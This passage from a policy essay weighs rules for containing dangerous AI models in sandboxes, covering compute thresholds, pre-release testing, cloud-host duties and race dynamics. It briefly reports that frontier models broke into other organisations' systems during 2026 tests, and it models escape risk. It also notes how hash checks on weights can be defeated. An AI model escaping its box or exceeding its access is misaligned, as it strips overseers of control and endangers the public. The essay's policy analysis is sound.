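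The cost of using a given AI ability can fall quickly. On hacking tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later and performing about as well overall, cost $0.28. The drop between another pair of models was much smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12 over four months. These are list prices for running a model, so they partly reflect how much profit each company wants, and they don't give the cost of training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

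Chips are also becoming more plentiful. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold a year. At the speed and rent assumed earlier, 10,000 chips take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of $139 million. The same ability then becomes cheaper as follows:

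| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for the same schedule | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,333 | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,111 | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 | $5 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 41 | $0.6 million |

After three years, a developer needs about 370 chips, few enough to escape a satellite search. Faster chips would reduce that number further. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the compute needed is assumed to fall. The developer would need 1,250 chips if it halved each year and ten if it fell tenfold each year.

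A fixed threshold soon stops covering the models it was written for. The model in the table would fall below the American states' limit of 10²⁶ operations almost immediately, and below the EU's limit of 10²⁵ after just over two years.

Legislators could lower the threshold at the same rate as the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. But after three years it would cover anyone with about $5 million to spend on training, which might include universities and many start-ups, each of them another possible violator. Legislators would also have to guess how fast algorithms will improve, or let a regulator lower the threshold, a power the FRONTIER Act doesn't grant. Adapting a published model takes very little compute, so the law would also have to count the operations used to train the original.

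The threshold doesn't always need to fall, because an ability can become less dangerous as defences improve. For example, a model that can find only flaws everybody has already fixed isn't much of a threat, even if it is cheap to build.

### Testing models before publication

A developer's last chance to control a model is just before publishing the weights. Z.ai partly used this chance with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners.

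Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, still higher than the previous model's score. Someone with the model's weights could also try to train the missing skills back into it.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. A company could meet that aim and still publish a model as dangerous as the best closed one. A containment rule would need an absolute limit on what a published model can do.

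Before a model is published, testers also have to predict what other people will do with it. They should at least remove its refusals, give it tools and train it further on dangerous tasks. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Even after thorough testing, someone might find a way to make a model perform better a year later. The developer could then restrict access to a closed model, but not to one it has already published.

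A testing law in California or the EU also doesn't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a model, and once one developer publishes it, anyone can get it. China's cooperation matters especially because its companies publish most of the leading open models. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, they could restrict some of the most dangerous releases.

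### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

Since the largest models need expensive hardware, many users depend on companies that rent out chips. A government could require these companies to check who their customers are and to stop running a model when ordered to. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks. A government could also require websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, to remove dangerous ones.

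This would let a shutdown order reach far beyond the developer's own servers. Cloud companies could also provide a standard box for dangerous open models, with restricted internet access and an alarm, so customers wouldn't have to build their own. That should work fairly well against accidents, because a careless customer would probably accept whatever box came with the service.

Duties on cloud companies and sites that host weights would work less well against people who intend harm. They can use their own chips, rent chips in a country without such duties, or share the weights directly. A cloud company could search for banned weights by their file hashes, but a customer could defeat this by changing a single number in the file. More thorough checks would mean inspecting customers' private work. Customer checks that apply only to large orders would miss anyone who rents eight chips.

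### Preparing for models that nobody can contain

If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, the months before it does are valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its hacking model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived with broadly similar abilities about five months later. According to a paper summary quoted by Mediafax, 13 American companies with early access disclosed about 40% more flaws than expected from a comparison with other large non-Chinese firms. However, Anthropic chose the companies, and they may already have been unusually good at finding flaws.

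Defenders who find a flaw also have to deliver the repair quickly, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the details of security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

It is still unclear how much harm open models have done. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, because little had changed in the month since GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is now nervous about it. He points out that attackers need more than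 a working exploit, since to use the Firefox attacks, for example, they would have to get people to visit a particular website.

Lambert's argument is reasonable for the models of 2026, but it has little bearing on a much more capable system that could do worldwide harm by itself. A lead of three to seven months in which to prepare would also help much less against an engineered virus than against a software attack, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to test and produce.

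## Is a rule that only some developers follow better than none?

A containment rule that covers only some developers can't stop the others from building or publishing a dangerous model. It could still prevent accidents and gain some time. But it could be worse than no rule if it slowed careful developers and let careless ones get ahead.

### What can a partial rule achieve?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, are all American. The US government could have required better boxes from all four without any other country's agreement. This is probably the best argument for a partial rule. These companies were already trying to contain their models, and preventing their accidents doesn't depend on what a developer outside the rule does. In the example of ten developers, a rule that nine of them followed still prevented most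 of the first year's risk.

A partial rule can also begin with the developers that are likely to build a dangerous system first. They would find out which boxes work, and others could then copy the designs for much less than they cost to develop. Biologists did something similar with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Abiri (2025) recalls in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that scientists voluntarily paused some of these experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to assess the risks. They agreed to resume with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments, and their rules became the basis of official American guidelines in 1976. The precedent is encouraging, although the biologists faced less commercial pressure than AI developers, who are competing for hundreds of billions of dollars.

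An early rule might make a wider agreement easier. Carlsmith argues that cooperation in a stag hunt becomes more likely the more credibly each side shows it will cooperate. A country that has already restrained its own companies has shown this by accepting a disadvantage, which should convince other countries more than a speech would.

Companies sometimes spread a strict rule themselves. After the European Union required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them worldwide, because making one version is cheaper than making two. However, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how governments and companies respond to each other's moves on AI regulation, don't expect Europe's AI rules to spread this way soon, because they think governments see AI as so important to their security and industry. They think cooperation is more likely within groups of allied countries. An American containment rule might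 therefore spread to Britain or Japan well before China adopted anything like it.

### Cheap tools for careless developers

A partial rule can help even developers it doesn't cover if it leads somebody to produce a good box that is cheap and easy to install. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that even research teams that doubt the danger could be persuaded to use containment tools if the tools were inexpensive. A sceptical team might refuse to spend $10 million on a precaution it considers pointless but accept one that took an afternoon to set up, and no inspector would have to find the team or prove that its model was dangerous.

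Sotala and Yampolskiy don't claim that ready-made containment tools would solve the problem. Every successful project would have to use the tools, at least until somebody knew how to build safe systems, and they don't trust everyone to use them. They also report that containment is much less reliable when a team adds it to a finished system than when the team designs the system with containment in mind. Ready-made tools would mostly be added to finished systems, so most would be less reliable.

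They also worry that a false sense of security could cancel out the benefit. Suppose each test of a model has a 0.2% chance of ending in an escape, and a team runs 100 tests a year. The chance of at least one escape that year is 18%. A new sandbox halves the risk of each test, but the team now feels safe enough to run 300 a year. The chance of at least one escape rises to 26%.

A partial rule could create the same problem on a larger scale if officials, customers or insurers took compliance as proof that a model was harmless. Containment shows only that a model has not escaped a particular box. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving a sandbox for a stated level of model ability and number of runs, and requiring a new test when either increased.

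### Can the leader afford to wait?

The case against a partial rule is strongest when a careless competitor is close behind. Suppose the leading developer tests its finished model in a box for three months before using it, while the next developer uses its own model as soon as it is finished. If the next developer is six months behind, the leader still starts using its model three months earlier. If the next developer is only two months behind, it starts a month before the leader.

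Carlsmith calls the first case "burning a lead", because the developer uses part of its advantage for safety without falling behind. He calls the second "dropping out of the race", because the developer slows down even though others will pass it. The measured gaps between the best closed and open models are roughly three to seven months, so a three-month stay in the box would use up between almost half and all of such a lead.

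A lead can also run out. If the leader lost three months on every model and the follower lost none, a six-month lead would last for two models. But containment needn't delay the leader by the full three months each time, because engineers can train the next model while the current one is in the box. They mainly lose the boxed model's help with their research.

Both examples assume that the follower works independently. The calculation changes if the follower copies the leader, for example by training on a released model's answers. Say the follower needs eight months to match the new model by itself, but only two months once the leader has released it. From outside, this follower also looks two months behind. But if the leader waits three months to release the model, the follower has nothing to copy until then and finishes in month five.

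| The follower | Ready if the leader doesn't wait | Ready if the leader waits three months | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently, six months behind | Month 6 | Month 6 | The leader stays three months ahead |
| Works independently, two months behind | Month 2 | Month 2 | The follower is ahead by one month |
| Copies the leader, two months behind | Month 2 | Month 5 | The leader stays two months ahead |

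When other developers copy the leader, slowing the leader slows them too. In this example, it delays the careless developer's model by three months, whereas it wouldn't delay an independent follower's model at all. The leader could wait almost eight months before the follower passed it. A short lead is therefore weak evidence that a developer can't wait without being overtaken, unless the follower could have kept up without help.

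Real followers probably do some of both. They can also copy without waiting for a release, by learning from published research or from people who change jobs.

The length of the wait can also change. According to Abiri, the US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law reformed the process, and about 9.9 months in the decade from 2012. The agency was also approving more drugs by then. If regulators could shorten a three-month AI review by the same proportion, it would take just over a month, and the developer with a two-month lead would stay ahead. A government that wants a partial rule to work should therefore pay for enough reviewers.

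### Does regulation move AI development elsewhere?

A strict rule might also lead a developer to move its work to a country without one. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with little oversight. But there is little evidence that regulation has moved AI development so far, and much of what companies offer as evidence is warnings.

One study of another industry suggests that regulation can have this effect. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens. In July 2017 the American securities regulator concluded that one such token was legally a security, which meant that many others might be too. The study compares eight world regions over 96 months and finds that, after the announcement, the number of offerings a month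 in Europe rose by about 14 relative to the other regions, even after allowing for the worldwide boom in these sales. Several European countries were offering clearer or friendlier rules at the time.

Sharma and colleagues caution that eight regions is a small sample and that other events could explain some of the change. The comparison with AI is also loose. A start-up can move a token sale by registering a company abroad, whereas a frontier developer needs a very large number of chips and data centers to house them. If it left the United States, it would still need chips that the US government can refuse to export.

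For AI itself, the evidence is weaker. Abiri cites a survey by the British industry group Tech Nation, in which 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the United Kingdom. These founders were only considering a move, and Tech Nation also blamed a shortage of talent and capital. Abiri also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policies and inflexible labour markets, and considers digital regulation a much smaller cause.

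Companies have more often kept products out of a market than moved their laboratories. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This could deprive Europeans of some useful products, but it wouldn't make the models safer, because they would still be running in California.

A company can't always escape a law by moving abroad. Yew and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act applies to companies abroad partly to stop them from avoiding it, so a developer that wants European customers gains less by leaving. This approach would work less well for containment, because a developer could move its most dangerous internal tests abroad without selling anything that came out of them.

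A rule that drives some development elsewhere can still be better than no rule. It increases the total risk only if the work moves somewhere more dangerous. Suppose a developer has a 20% yearly chance of a catastrophic escape without a rule and 1% with one, but the rule might push the work to a place where the chance is 30%. The rule still reduces the expected risk unless the chance of a move is above about two-thirds. If the risk in the new place were also 20%, the rule could never increase the total, because a move would only return the risk to its original level.

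No government has imposed a strict containment rule on a frontier developer, so nobody knows how likely governments are to do so. Existing laws are a poor guide because they let developers choose their own precautions.

### What if the careful developers fall behind?

Developers at the frontier can influence how others behave. They can study the newest models, hire good researchers and get the attention of governments. A careful developer that fell behind might lose some of this influence to a less careful one.

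Whether that outweighs the benefit of containment depends on how harm occurs. Consider two developers:

- The careful one's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer doesn't contain it and 10% if it does.
- The careless one's system has a 40% chance.

If only the first system to arrive can do serious harm, the total risk depends heavily on which developer finishes first. Suppose the careless developer has a 20% chance of finishing first when the careful one doesn't stop to contain its system. The total risk is then 24%. Containment lowers that risk as long as the careless developer's chance of finishing first stays below about 47%. If that chance rises to 40%, the total risk falls to 22%. If it rises to 60%, the total risk increases to 28%.

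If instead either system could cause a catastrophe regardless of which came first, the total risk would be 52% without containment and 46% with it. The careful developer couldn't increase the risk by waiting, but it couldn't reduce the risk much either.

A developer that contains its AI should lose less influence than one that pauses entirely, because its researchers can keep studying the model in the box. Carlsmith points out that even a developer that leaves the race could spend more of its resources on safety research and share the results with the developers still racing. This would help only if they used the results, and a competitor rushing ahead without containment might not.

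The fear of falling behind is greater when the competitor is an authoritarian state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

Carlsmith takes seriously the fear that a democracy could lose its lead in AI because it regulated its own companies and an authoritarian rival did not, or because an international slowdown gave the rival time to catch up. In the worst case, the rival could use AI to achieve permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

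*Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the idea that the "good guys" should hurry to stay in front, mainly because current methods don't produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it makes little difference who builds it first. The argument is persuasive for a system that nobody could control, but weaker for one that its builder probably could, because then it matters a lot who builds it.

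Abiri argues instead that leads in AI last for months, not years, so a country that gives up safety for a lead gets very little in return. But if leads are that short, a careful developer who is ahead also has little time to spend on containment.

China regulates AI too. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months during a compulsory security assessment, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. These assessments mainly affect services offered to the public, so they probably don't delay the internal systems that worry American officials most.

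### Would enforcement give too much power to a few?

Howard wrote his 2023 essay in response to proposals for safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He warned that a licensing board would decide who could build the world's most powerful technology, and so could become the world's most powerful group. Established companies would try to influence its decisions, and new ones would need its permission to compete with them. He also thought the effects might be impossible to undo.

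Howard preferred rules on how AI is used. Anyone who did harm with a model would be liable, and companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. Governments could also protect the infrastructure itself. For instance, he thought that securing every DNA-printing machine against misuse would be a big job but much less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

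Securing infrastructure is a good idea with or without a containment rule, but the escapes of 2026 showed that rules on use can come too late. Howard also argued that there was time to wait, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. After three years of very fast progress, that estimate looks much too low.

Regulating only the people who use a model can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game between a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular purpose. The first company chooses how much to invest in safety, the second can then add more, and they share the revenue from the finished product. In the simplest version, a safer product earns more.

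In a simple example based on their formulas, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the amount it adds.

| Rule | Model builder adds | Second company adds | Total safety | Builder's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The second company must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
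| The builder must add 0.55, and the product must reach 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the builder stops investing because it knows the law will force the other company to make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than without any rule. In the last row, each company knows the other has to do its part, so safety improves and both make more money.

The figures are invented, and the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation. It is also about product quality, not escapes. But it shows that a partial rule can do harm because of whom it covers, even if everyone it covers obeys. A law that required only cloud companies to box the AI models they host could do such harm, because developers might then do less to make those models safe.

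Carlsmith is less worried about domestic AI rules concentrating power than about international ones, because governments already have similar power over other technologies. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground an aeroplane without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. An AI regulator could similarly approve or stop a model without controlling it. This answers part of Howard's objection well, although large companies could still try to influence the regulator.

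A neutral regulator is much harder to find for rival countries. An international body that had to approve the next American system might need to see the United States' most secret methods, which the country would expect to leak to China. The countries could avoid this problem by sharing their methods or merging their projects, or one of them could enforce the rule on everybody else. Carlsmith worries most about the options that put AI development or overwhelming military force under one authority.

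He also worries about the surveillance needed to be sure that nobody anywhere is secretly improving AI algorithms. This is a point in favour of a partial rule. A government can supervise a few large companies with inspectors and audits, but catching the last small violator might mean watching almost everyone who does AI research, and the extra safety may not justify giving a government that much power.

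Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and giving their powers an expiry date. He also notes that unrestrained AI development can concentrate power, in companies as well as governments, so having no rule doesn't avoid Howard's problem.

### When is a partial rule better than none?

The balance depends on a few conditions that a government could try to assess before it passed a rule.

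| Condition | A partial rule helps most when | It can be worse than no rule when |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | The covered developers are further ahead than the time containment takes, or the others copy them | A careless developer that works independently is close behind |
| Who the violators are | They have weak systems, or need the leader's models or chips | They are as capable as the covered developers and less careful |
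| Which system does the harm | The leader's system is the main danger, or each accident adds to the total | The first system decides everything, and waiting lets a careless developer build it |
| Where the work goes | Most of it stays under the rule | Most of it moves somewhere more dangerous |

If the harm depends only on the worst developer, a rule that leaves out that developer does little good. It also does little damage, unless it makes that developer stronger or leads people to think they are safe.

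A weak violator can become a strong one if the leader waits long enough. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a leader stopped completely, a rogue developer with 10% of its compute would catch up in just over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the developer with 10% could take between 17 and 47 months. Progress might also slow if the leader's research stopped, or speed up if AI did more of the research. In any case, keeping an AI in a box for three months is fairly safe against such a developer, but pausing for ten years is not.

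Finally, somebody has to use the time gained to reduce the danger from AI. Delay also does harm, because people die every year of diseases that a safe and very capable AI might cure, and humanity faces other dangers that it might reduce. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future at about 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

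He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years if the initial danger were fairly high. But his calculation assumes that everyone waits. Under a partial rule, the benefit is smaller because developers outside the rule carry on, and it could be close to zero if those who follow it left their models in a box without studying them. The rule should therefore allow safety research inside the box, including research by the boxed model itself.

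Carlsmith also suggests that safety standards may need to change if unapproved projects start to catch up. A regulator could shorten the time an AI must stay in the box when a careless competitor got close, to keep the leading developer from being overtaken. But every developer would then have a reason to exaggerate how close its competitors were. If the law includes such an exception, the regulator should decide when it applies, using its own evidence about the competitor.
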